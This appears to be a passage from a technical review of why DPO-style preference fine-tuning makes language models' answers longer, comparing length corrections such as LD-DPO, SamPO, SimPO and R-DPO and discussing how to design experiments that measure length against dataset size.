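Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the length gap by training the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, on three sets of UltraFeedback pairs: 27,000 whose chosen response was longer, 27,000 whose chosen response was shorter, and the full 61,000. The results below are benchmark scores in per cent. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, IFEval of instructions that a program can check (such as a minimum number of words), and MMLU of multiple-choice questions.

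| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 40.6 | 37.2 | 55.5 | 49.7 |
| Longer chosen | 41.2 | 37.9 | 55.9 | 51.0 |
| Shorter chosen | 34.5 | 6.0 | 54.9 | 40.6 |
| All | 42.6 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 52.0 |

Training on shorter chosen responses almost eliminated the ability to follow checkable instructions but hardly changed scores on MMLU, which needs no written answer. Lu and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to underestimated rewards. The stopping model suggests a more specific explanation. When every chosen response is shorter, the margin rises with $h$ and grows without limit as $h$ approaches one, because $\log(1-h)$ falls without limit. The DPO loss would then favour answers that stop almost at once, which would fail most of IFEval. This remains a guess, because the comparison gives scores but not response lengths.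 The comparison with the full set also mixes two changes, because that set is more than twice as large as either subset.

### Reducing the influence of the extra tokens

Liu et al. and Lu et al. each propose a loss that still sums over tokens, as DPO does, but reduces the longer response's advantage.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, treats the tokens beyond the shorter response's length separately. If $k$ is the length of the shorter response, LD-DPO replaces the log-probability of each response with

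$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le k}\log\pi_\theta(y_t) + \alpha\sum_{t>k}\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$ it ignores everything after position $k$.

SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and sums the log-probability ratios of only those tokens. The totals for the two responses then have the same number of terms.

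The table shows mean response lengths in tokens, including those for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens. The first eight rows come from training on UltraFeedback and testing on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two come from the human comparisons that Ferrara and colleagues used.

| Source | Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, SFT | 220 | 266 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
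| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, SFT | 167 | 235 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2 7B, SFT | 173 | 204 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | 430 | 399 | 356 |
| Lu and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, SFT | 262 | 372 | 336 | 339 | – |
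| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 421 | 422 | 375 | 375 | – |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, SFT | 289 | 385 | – | 421 | – |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 310 | 378 | – | 383 | – |

Liu and colleagues summarise the growth in answer length under DPO as 10 to 40%, and the six AlpacaEval figures range from 8 to 41%. They also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. Answers there grew for five of the six models but fell from 359 to 321 tokens for Qwen2 7B Instruct.

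LD-DPO brought all six models' AlpacaEval answers below their starting length and had the highest length-controlled win rate on each model. Liu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 for each model but list only one setting for each competing method, so the comparison may favor LD-DPO. The best $\alpha$ for the three instruction-tuned models was between 0.3 and 0.6. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering $\alpha$ below 0.5 made answers worse and only slightly shorter, evidently because the extra tokens contained something worth learning.

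In a further test on that model, discounting the extra tokens only when the chosen response was longer reduced the mean response length from 393 to 352 tokens. Discounting them only when the rejected response was longer reduced it to 351, and doing both reduced it to 308. The two halves of the correction had nearly the same effect, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Liu and colleagues that verbosity comes mainly from longer chosen responses.

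The stopping model doesn't explain the result either. In that model, LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the margin from 0.017 to 0.029 for the step from 200 to 300 tokens, because the end token of the shorter, rejected response still counts in full while that of the longer response counts for half. Making end tokens unlikely then lowers the loss more, so correcting pairs with a longer chosen response should lengthen answers, but Liu and colleagues measured the reverse. The stopping model omits the content and style that the extra tokens carry in a real network, as well as the effect of the preceding text on the end token's probability.

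The results for SamPO vary more. It removed between 9% and 59% of DPO's length growth in the six settings of Liu and colleagues. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, it made Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses shorter than they were before preference fine-tuning. But Ferrara and colleagues found that it made their smaller model's answers 36 tokens longer than DPO did. Each mean was taken over three seeds and had a confidence interval of about 4 tokens. On their larger model, the difference between SamPO and DPO was within the noise.

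DPO's effect on length varies between studies. Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses grew by 67 tokens in Liu and colleagues' study but by only 1 in Lu and colleagues', although both trained on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's extensive earlier fine-tuning kept its length stable, but the model had the same earlier fine-tuning in the other study. The starting lengths on the same benchmark also differed, at 326 and 421 tokens, so the decoding settings probably did too.

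### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO replaces each total with a mean:

$$\Delta = \beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} s_{w,t} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} s_{l,t}\right)$$

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, also averages, but it leaves out the reference model and subtracts a fixed target $\gamma$, so that the chosen response has to win by some distance:

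$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes length-normalised DPO as bringing SimPO's averaging into DPO, and credits it with better responses and less verbosity. R-DPO, by Park and colleagues, still sums log-probabilities over tokens but adds an explicit penalty on length.

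Malladi's justification for averaging assumes that the preference labels come from a language model whose reward is the response's length multiplied by some underlying quality per token. To train on quality alone, we divide by length, and setting this quality equal to the average log-probability gives a SimPO-type loss. She calls the derivation hand-wavy and says she worked backwards from the answer. Its main assumption, that reward is proportional to length, is also stronger than the data support. In *PIKA*, length explained only about a tenth of the variation in a reward model's scores.

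Averaging does remove the advantage in the first example of this section. If every log-ratio is 0.01, both means are 0.01 and the margin is zero. *Limite 1B* presents this as removing the bias, and uses $\beta = 5$. But the end token behaves differently. In the stopping model the averaged margin is

$$\Delta = \beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\right)\left(\log\frac{1-h}{1-h_0} - \log\frac{h}{h_0}\right)$$

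Each response has one end token, but the two no longer cancel because the loss divides the chosen response's log-ratio by 300 and the rejected response's by 200. Making the end token less likely therefore lowers the chosen response's term less than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 5$, moving the mean length from 200 to 300 tokens adds about 0.003 to the margin, compared with 0.017 under ordinary DPO. The margin can also grow without limit, because $-\log h$ does so as $h$ approaches zero.

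The drop from 0.017 to 0.003 is partly an effect of scale. For responses averaging 250 tokens, $\beta = 5$ gives each token a weight of 0.02, a fifth of its weight in ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 25$ the weights match and the step adds 0.017 again, so averaging by itself does not reduce the incentive in this model.

Because the margin has no ceiling, some finite length always minimises the loss if the data contain both pairs where the longer response is chosen and pairs where the shorter one is, but that length can be very large. For example, if the two responses in each pair have 225 and 175 tokens and $\beta = 5$, the mean length that minimises the loss is about 700 tokens when the longer response is chosen in 50.2% of pairs, and over 100,000 when it is chosen in 51%.

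Lu and colleagues tested a length-normalised DPO that multiplies both means by the average length of the pair, which restores the scale of ordinary DPO. On Tülu 2 it produced answers of 283 tokens, compared with 372 under DPO and 262 before training. It therefore removed about four fifths of the growth, whereas the stopping model predicts almost no reduction. Most of the growth on Tülu 2 may have come from changes shared by ordinary tokens, which averaging neutralises, and little from the end token, but the lengths alone can't confirm this. SamPO scored better than the averaged version on AlpacaEval, and Lu and colleagues preferred SamPO because averaging discards the variation between tokens.

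SimPO's answers were longer than the starting model's but shorter than DPO's in all six settings that Liu and colleagues tested. SimPO could also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and were often as brief as "Sure!", while DPO's averaged 250 and might have run much longer without the 256-token cap. SimPO's summaries of Reddit posts averaged 32 tokens and DPO's 54, and some of SimPO's were ungrammatical.

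### Separating a taste for length from quality

Two more recent papers try to separate raters' preference for length from the quality of the response. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict an unwanted attribute, such as relative length, from the internal states of the reward model used in RLHF. They penalise the reward model when the prediction succeeds. DPO has no separate reward model to correct in this way.

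BA-DPO, the 2026 method of Ferrara and colleagues, puts the correction into the DPO loss. It adds a number $\theta$ to the margin when the chosen response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the rejected one, and subtracts it in the opposite case. Training adjusts $\theta$ along with the network. In the example with mixed pairs, the loss is then lowest when $\sigma(m+\theta) = p$. A suitable $\theta$ satisfies this with $m = 0$, so the length of the language model's responses need not change.

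Other combinations of $m$ and $\theta$ fit equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels aren't enough to determine whether length deserves a higher reward or all the annotators simply like it. Which combination training reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly each part learns. In their data, among pairs with such a difference in length, the longer response won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99), but the learned $\theta$ reached only 0.69 to 0.81. BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's growth in response length on both models.

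In the same data, annotators favoured responses with Markdown, the markup for headings and lists, almost exactly as strongly as they favoured longer ones, with log-odds of 0.98. DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between seeds. This would be expected if DPO amplifies length in particular, but a token count and a share of responses are on different scales, and one may be easier to change through training than the other.

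Ferrara and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward had become less dependent on length. They compared how well it predicted annotators' choices on pairs with a large difference in length and on pairs without one. On the larger model, accuracy was higher on the pairs with a large difference, by 9.5 percentage points under DPO and 6.1 points under SamPO. SamPO made the ranking of responses less dependent on length, but the answers were no shorter.

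## How responses grow longer than the training examples

Models trained with DPO can write answers much longer than the chosen responses in their training data. Park and colleagues measured this extra length on two datasets of human comparisons and traced it to how DPO's implicit reward behaves on text outside the training data.

### Answers twice as long as the data

One of their datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH), contains conversations with an assistant. The other, Reddit TL;DR, contains forum posts with short summaries. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, by 3.9 tokens in HH and 2.7 in TL;DR.

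| Dataset | Response | Mean tokens | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Chosen | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| HH | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| TL;DR | Chosen | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

After SFT, Park and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, normally for one epoch. For each setting, they sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts, with a cap of 512 tokens. The answers averaged about twice the length of the responses in the data and were longest at the smallest $\beta$.

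One of their HH examples is a user who is moving house and asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answers "No." The DPO model writes about 120 words, which include advice to buy the driver's manual from Amazon and a remark about plastic packaging. (Park and colleagues picked the example to show their own method at its best, so it isn't necessarily typical.)

### The implicit reward outside the training data

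In RLHF, the reward model scores new text from the language model throughout training. The standard explanation for runaway length is that these scores become unreliable once the text no longer resembles the reward model's training data. DPO doesn't score new text during training, so this explanation seemed not to apply to it.

Park and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward still has the same weakness. They calculated it for the responses in the dataset and for new answers from the trained model, then fitted a straight line to predict reward from length. Length predicted little or nothing on the dataset's responses, but it explained 30 to 46% of the variance on the model's own answers (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). They concluded that DPO, like RLHF, exploits errors in its reward on out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the training data.

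*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes using a trained model's implicit reward to build a new preference dataset. The winning responses in this dataset were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, whereas the length differences in UltraFeedback were centred close to zero. Subtracting a length term from the reward made the length differences in the new dataset much more even.

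*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the DPO loss allows responses to grow longer than the training examples. The loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one pair that prefers A to B and another that prefers B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards. A model that gives nearly all its probability to C, which is in neither pair, can therefore have the same loss as one that splits its probability between A and B. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, a small recurrent network moved substantial probability to sequences outside its data, though the results were noisy from run to run.

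This freedom explains how a model can come to write answers longer than any in the data, but not why it doesn't write shorter ones instead. The stopping model in the previous section supplies one reason, since its loss goes on falling after the answers have passed the length of the chosen response. An appendix by Rafailov and colleagues suggests another. They treat each token as a decision, and give every token except the end token a bonus for what may follow it:

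$$V = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of choosing $a$ as the next token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary, including continuations that never occur in the data. For a small $\beta$, the expression is close to the largest estimate, so a single overestimated continuation can raise it. The end token has no continuation, so its value is not raised in this way, and overestimates favour continuing the response. This would fit the longer answers at small $\beta$, but it is an interpretation, and the researchers did not measure these values in a language model.

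### What the regression can establish

The regression shows that reward and length are correlated on the model's own answers but hardly at all on the training data, so checking the dataset alone would have missed the correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a reward's reliance on length depends on the responses used to estimate it as well as on the reward itself.

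It can't establish that the reward caused the growth, because the implicit reward is calculated from the trained model's probabilities. Saying that the model exploits its implicit reward largely describes the same change twice.

The total log-ratio also tends to rise with length whatever the model has learned, because the average log-ratio of each token the trained model writes is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Suppose answers average 150 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the divergence is 0.02 per token, near the 0.018 that Ferrara and colleagues measured on their larger model. For small, independent changes, the variance of each token's log-ratio is about twice the divergence, or 0.04. Differences in length then add $(100 \times 0.02)^2 = 4$ to the variance of the total, and variation between tokens adds $150 \times 0.04 = 6$. Length would therefore explain 40% of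 the variance even if training had taught the model nothing about length.

The average log-ratio needn't be positive on the dataset's responses, because the trained model didn't write them, so the contrast between the two sets of responses could arise in the same way. Park and colleagues also found the relationship in models trained with a length penalty, whose answers were hardly longer than the SFT model's. We would expect this if much of the relationship is simple accumulation.

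Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, showed directly, though more or less by accident, that pressure on the end token can keep a model from ending its answers. They used DPO to help a model recall facts it had already stored. In most of their pairs the rejected response was factually correct, and they reversed the preference on those pairs. Training then lowered the probability of the chosen responses, including their end tokens, and the model repeated itself endlessly unless they left the end token out of the log-probability sums. The reversed pairs make this an unusual case.

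### A penalty on length

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a cost of $\alpha$ for each token:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

From here the derivation follows that of DPO, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. To get the best model, $\pi^*$, we multiply the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$ and rescale. Solving for the reward then gives

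$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The annotators' choices depend on the difference between the two rewards, in which $Z(x)$ cancels as before. The new loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The last term raises the margin when the chosen response is longer, which reduces how much the model learns from that pair, because pairs with higher margins get less weight in training. The term thus accounts for the part of each preference for a longer response that length already explains. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a difference of 100 tokens, the margin starts at +1 if the chosen response is longer and at −1 if it is shorter. The two pairs then start with weights of 0.27 and 0.73, whereas both would start at 0.5 in ordinary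 DPO.

With $\alpha = 0.01$ on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR, answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's, but their lengths no longer fell far outside the range of the data. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's chosen responses. At the same $\beta$, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons per setting, a 90% confidence interval is about ±5 percentage points, so the comparison could not reliably detect small effects.

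Park and colleagues report gains of nearly 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR from a different comparison, between R-DPO at a small $\beta$ and ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. They chose these settings because the two models wrote answers of similar length. The length penalty allowed the model to learn more from the data without writing longer answers, but much of the benefit came from the smaller $\beta$.

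The penalties were also stronger than seems necessary to offset the length gap. At the start of training, the average push on length is roughly proportional to $\mathbb{E}[g]/2 - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]/4$, where $g$ is a pair's length gap. This is zero when $\alpha = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, the means and standard deviations above give an $\alpha$ of about 0.0007 for HH and 0.014 for TL;DR. Park and colleagues used values 14 and 3.5 times as large, and the answers still grew slightly. Some of the growth therefore probably came from the content of the chosen responses, not just the length gap.

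The effect of a given $\alpha$ also varies between experiments. Ferrara and colleagues found that 0.02 shrank answers from around 300 tokens to 138, and settled on 0.005. Their annotators favoured longer responses with log-odds of about 1. For a gap of 200 tokens, 0.005 adds exactly 1 to the margin, while 0.02 adds 4. Yet when Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback with $\alpha = 0.05$, its answers on MT-Bench averaged 269 tokens, compared with 276 under ordinary DPO and 252 after SFT. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the right value evidently can't be carried over from one dataset or training setup to another.

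In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO with a length penalty coefficient of 0.005 removed 77% of the growth in response length seen under DPO on the smaller model and 89% on the larger. But at that setting, the implicit reward was about 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting annotators' choices on pairs with a large difference in length than on other pairs. They interpret this as a sign that the model had come to prefer the shorter response. At 0.02, the share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, above the level under DPO, possibly because the model was adding formatting in place of length.

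Lamparth and colleagues saw a more harmful shift in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a per-token penalty at three strengths, including zero, using four seeds for each. The penalty shortened answers, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both effects. The same may not happen under DPO, but a shorter average response is not enough to show that a correction has worked.

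### Length and distance from the reference model

Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between answer length and KL divergence from the reference model, although smaller values of $\beta$ increased both. Models trained with R-DPO could also move further from the reference model without producing longer answers, so length does not seem to be simply a by-product of distance. Park and colleagues suggest that annotators respond to several features and that length accounts for only part of the distance.

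The stopping model suggests another reason for the weak link, which is that responses can grow much longer with little KL divergence. Doubling the mean length from 200 to 400 tokens by changing only the stopping probability produces a divergence of just 0.31 for a whole response, whereas the 385-token answers of Ferrara and colleagues had a divergence of about 13. In a real network the extra text adds some divergence of its own, but a limit on KL can evidently still allow a large increase in length.

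### Early convergence

The original DPO paper reported that on HH the method does best within a few hundred steps and then stops improving. Park and colleagues attribute this to length. They trained for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$, with and without the penalty, and tested the model at intervals. (They give the penalty as 0.1, ten times the largest value in their main comparisons on HH, which may be a slip.)

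Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, and its answers nearly doubled in length over the same period. After that, length and KL divergence kept rising but the win rate did not. With the penalty, length hardly changed and the win rate rose throughout. At the end, the penalised model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, its answers were little more than half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

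On their account, a model trained with DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which a judge that favors length rates more highly, and then fails to pick up subtler features of the data. The judge's preference for length can explain the early rise in win rate, but not, by itself, why the win rate then stalled even though the answers were still getting longer. The added text may have become bad enough to cancel the advantage of length, or the judge's preference for length may level off. The steady gains under the penalty suggest that ordinary DPO wasn't learning all it could from HH.

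### Smaller models and tighter budgets

Park and colleagues tested one main model size and noted that they could not say how the effect changes with scale. Rafailov and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, studied this using TL;DR and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model for one epoch on 92,000 pairs at each of seven values of $\beta$, which they treat as seven KL budgets, or allowances for moving away from the reference model.

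They also compared three losses, each a function of $z$, the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. DPO uses $-\log\sigma(z)$, which always falls as $z$ grows. IPO uses $(z-1)^2$, which is smallest at $z=1$, and SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-z)$, which falls until $z$ reaches 1 and then stays at zero.

The paper is mainly about over-optimisation, in which further training makes a model worse. Under all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with wide KL budgets mostly did best within the first quarter of the epoch, or about 180 steps, and then declined. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and got worse almost immediately. A length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so the model was not exploiting length alone.

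For each model size and checkpoint, they fitted the regression

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

to the model's own answers on held-out prompts. Length explained far more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and, at every size, more under a smaller KL budget. This does not contradict the finding that a small $\beta$ gives longer answers. The regression measures how much of the change in probability lines up with length, not how long the answers are.

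From these results Rafailov and colleagues form a hypothesis. When capacity is limited, either because the model is small or because its KL budget is, the model relies more on simple features. Length is about as simple as a feature can be, since a network can track it with no understanding of the topic, whereas a preference for the more accurate of two summaries is useful only to a model that can tell which one is accurate. The low KL cost of extra length fits this too, as a model with little room to move can still afford it. (If the hypothesis is right, it also bears on what happens when the data are limited, which a later section takes up.)

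Of the two findings, the one on the KL budget supports it better. In the accumulation example above, halving the divergence from 0.02 to 0.01 per token reduces the share of variance that length explains from 40% to 25%, and doubling it to 0.04 raises the share to 57%. The 1-billion-parameter model had much higher divergences than the others at the same $\beta$, so accumulation alone could account for some of its stronger link with length. For the KL budget, accumulation would produce the opposite of what Rafailov and colleagues report. However, they use "budget" inconsistently. The main text attributes the early decline in win rate to wide budgets, while a caption in the appendix attributes the same pattern to a low one. If "smaller" also meant a weaker constraint in the length result, accumulation would be enough to explain that result.

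### Newer and larger models

Later studies confirm that DPO usually lengthens answers, but not that it doubles their length. Among the models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in the previous section, the largest increase in length over the starting model on AlpacaEval was 42%, and one model's answers barely changed. These studies compare answers with the starting model's rather than with the training responses, so they do not directly test whether answers became longer than the training responses.

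The evidence that model size affects growth is suggestive at best. Ferrara and colleagues found growth of 33% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 22% for one with 8 billion, in line with the simple-feature hypothesis. But the models came from different families, and the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller model but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger. Phi-2 is about the same size as the Pythia model whose answers doubled, yet its answers grew by only 9%. This shows that parameter count alone can't predict the growth, though it doesn't refute an effect of size, because the training data and test prompts also differed.

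Rafailov and colleagues checked their over-optimisation result on a newer model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, using the HH dataset. The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. They did not repeat the length regressions in this check, so those cover only one summarisation dataset and one family of models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

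## How to measure length at different dataset sizes

To find out how dataset size affects response length, researchers have to train the same starting model on different numbers of preference pairs and compare the lengths of the responses. Keeping everything else the same is hard because a larger dataset usually means more training steps, and sometimes different prompts or a different length gap between chosen and rejected responses.

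### Subsets, seeds and test prompts

In a sound experiment, researchers shuffle the full dataset and take the first 100 pairs, the first 1,000, the first 10,000 and so on. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so two neighbouring sizes differ only in the added pairs. The researchers then repeat the whole series with several shuffles and training seeds. They keep the starting model, β and the batch size the same in every run.

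Each dataset size needs several training runs because random variation between runs often creates a false peak in length. Suppose that dataset size has no effect on length and we train one model at each of four sizes. Each model is equally likely to give the longest answers, so half the time the longest answers come from one of the two middle sizes, and length appears to rise and then fall as the dataset grows. If mean length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 tokens, the difference in mean length between two sizes has a standard error of 21 tokens with one run per size and 9.5 tokens with five.

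Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, ran into this problem when they measured quality. They pooled three public datasets, drew random subsets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the 67,248 training pairs, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each with DPO, using three seeds. The improvement on MT-Bench generally rose with the amount of data but dipped at 60%. Two runs followed similar curves, while the other diverged from them mainly at the middle sizes. If a model wins 40% of the 80 questions and loses 25%, with one verdict per question, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the dip may be noise. (At 100%, all three runs used the same pairs, so their agreement there tells us nothing about the effect of sampling.)

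Every model should answer the same held-out prompts, with the same template, temperature and cap on length. It also helps to subtract the starting model's length on each prompt before averaging, since some prompts need much longer answers than others. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens across 500 prompts, and the starting and fine-tuned models' lengths have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the average increase in length is then 5.2 tokens, compared with 9.5 if the two models answered different prompts. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, similarly groups answers by their length relative to the starting model's answer to the same question.

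The experiment also needs a comparison with SFT, run from the same starting model on the chosen responses of each subset for the same number of steps. If the chosen responses are longer than the starting model's answers, SFT should lengthen the answers too, and only the growth beyond what SFT produces is specific to training on preferences.

### Epochs or steps

The main confound is the number of training steps. The table shows how it arises with a batch size of 50.

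| Dataset size | Steps in one epoch | Epochs in 200 steps | Distinct pairs seen in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 |

Training every model for one epoch shows how the answers change if a developer collects more pairs and uses each once, but it can't separate the effect of the extra pairs from that of the extra steps. A model trained on 100 pairs gets two updates, so its answers will hardly change whatever the pairs contain, and length will probably seem to grow with dataset size.

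Training every model for 200 steps shows whether the variety of the pairs matters for a given number of updates. However, the model with 100 pairs sees each one 100 times and may memorise them. The runs with 10,000 and 50,000 pairs are effectively the same, because both models see 10,000 distinct pairs once. Using all 50,000 pairs would take 1,000 steps per run, and the smallest dataset would then repeat 500 times.

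A more informative method is to train for 1,000 steps at every dataset size and measure length along the way. At step 20, the models with 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 pairs have each been trained on 1,000 distinct pairs once, so their answers should be equally long, apart from noise. The variety of the data can affect length only after the smaller datasets start to repeat. If the lengths differ by more than noise before then, the runs differ in something other than dataset size.

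Runs with equal training time can take different numbers of steps. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used SFT to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to recognise paraphrases. In about 15 minutes, the model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2 with two epochs on 283,000 examples and 82.3 with ten epochs on 28,300. But at their batch size of 128, the run on the larger dataset took about 4,400 steps and the run on the smaller one about 2,200. Their 30-minute run on the smaller dataset is a fairer comparison because it also took about 4,400 steps, and it scored only about 82.9. More distinct examples therefore helped even at equal steps, at least for classification, where response length plays no part.

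### Learning-rate schedules and checkpoints

Most training runs vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO schedule in which the learning rate rises to its peak over the first 5% of the steps, stays there for the next 20%, and then decays to zero. These are percentages of the total, so a longer run stretches the schedule. At step 200, a 200-step run has a learning rate of zero, while a 1,000-step run is still at its peak.

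If the learning rate's initial rise is linear, the updates of the 200-step run add up to the equivalent of 95 steps at the peak rate, while the 1,000-step run has had the equivalent of 175 by step 200. So if we compare a finished run on 10,000 pairs with the step-200 checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) of a run on 50,000 pairs, the model from the longer run will probably have changed more and may write longer answers, although both have trained on the same number of distinct pairs. We can avoid this by holding the learning rate constant after a short initial rise, or by doing a separate run for every combination of dataset size and number of steps.

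Checkpoint selection can also create or hide a peak in length. Researchers often save several checkpoints during a run and report only the best. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), for example, trained on 1,000 pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous checkpoint's, and stopped training when an average win rate fell. If the judge favours long answers, training may continue for as long as the answers keep getting longer. If the selection rule picks an early checkpoint at some dataset sizes and a late one at others, the differences in length are partly due to the rule.

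Feng and Yang's other experiment shows how large this effect can be. They trained GPT-2 with DPO to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using 65, 97 or 325 preference pairs. They reported the best of eight epochs, which was epoch 4 with 65 pairs, epoch 2 with 97 and epoch 0 with 325. Epoch 0 is apparently the SFT model before any DPO training, since their scores are identical. At a batch size of 8, the reported models had therefore received about 33, 24 and no updates. Measuring length on these checkpoints would have shown no growth with 325 pairs, even if responses had grown longer during training.

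A study of length should therefore report response lengths at a final step fixed in advance and at earlier steps. Selecting the best checkpoint is still useful for developers who want the best model, but that is a different goal from measuring length.

### The choice of β and learning rate

Response length also depends on the training settings, which researchers often tune for quality. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a Phi-3 Medium model on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness. They tried DPO with five values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, several learning rates, and one or three epochs, and ran similar searches for SimPO and length-normalised DPO. A separate reward model scored the answers.

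At the best settings for each method, DPO's answers averaged 119.8 tokens. Length-normalised DPO's were 15.9% shorter and SimPO's 22.9% shorter, with similar rewards. But the advantage shrank when Ahrabian and colleagues included more high-scoring settings. Among the best 25% of settings, length-normalised DPO produced more of the very long answers than DPO did, which a comparison at one setting per method would have missed.

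The same problem affects comparisons between dataset sizes. If researchers tune separately at each size, they may choose $\beta = 0.05$ and three epochs for 1,000 pairs but $\beta = 0.1$ and one epoch for 10,000, and these settings alone would make the lengths differ. If they tune only on 10,000 pairs, the settings may work poorly at other sizes. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) partly controls the design by using 1,000 steps at a batch size of 128 for every run, but it selects β and the learning rate by benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of pairs in one search, which is sensible for building a good model but makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

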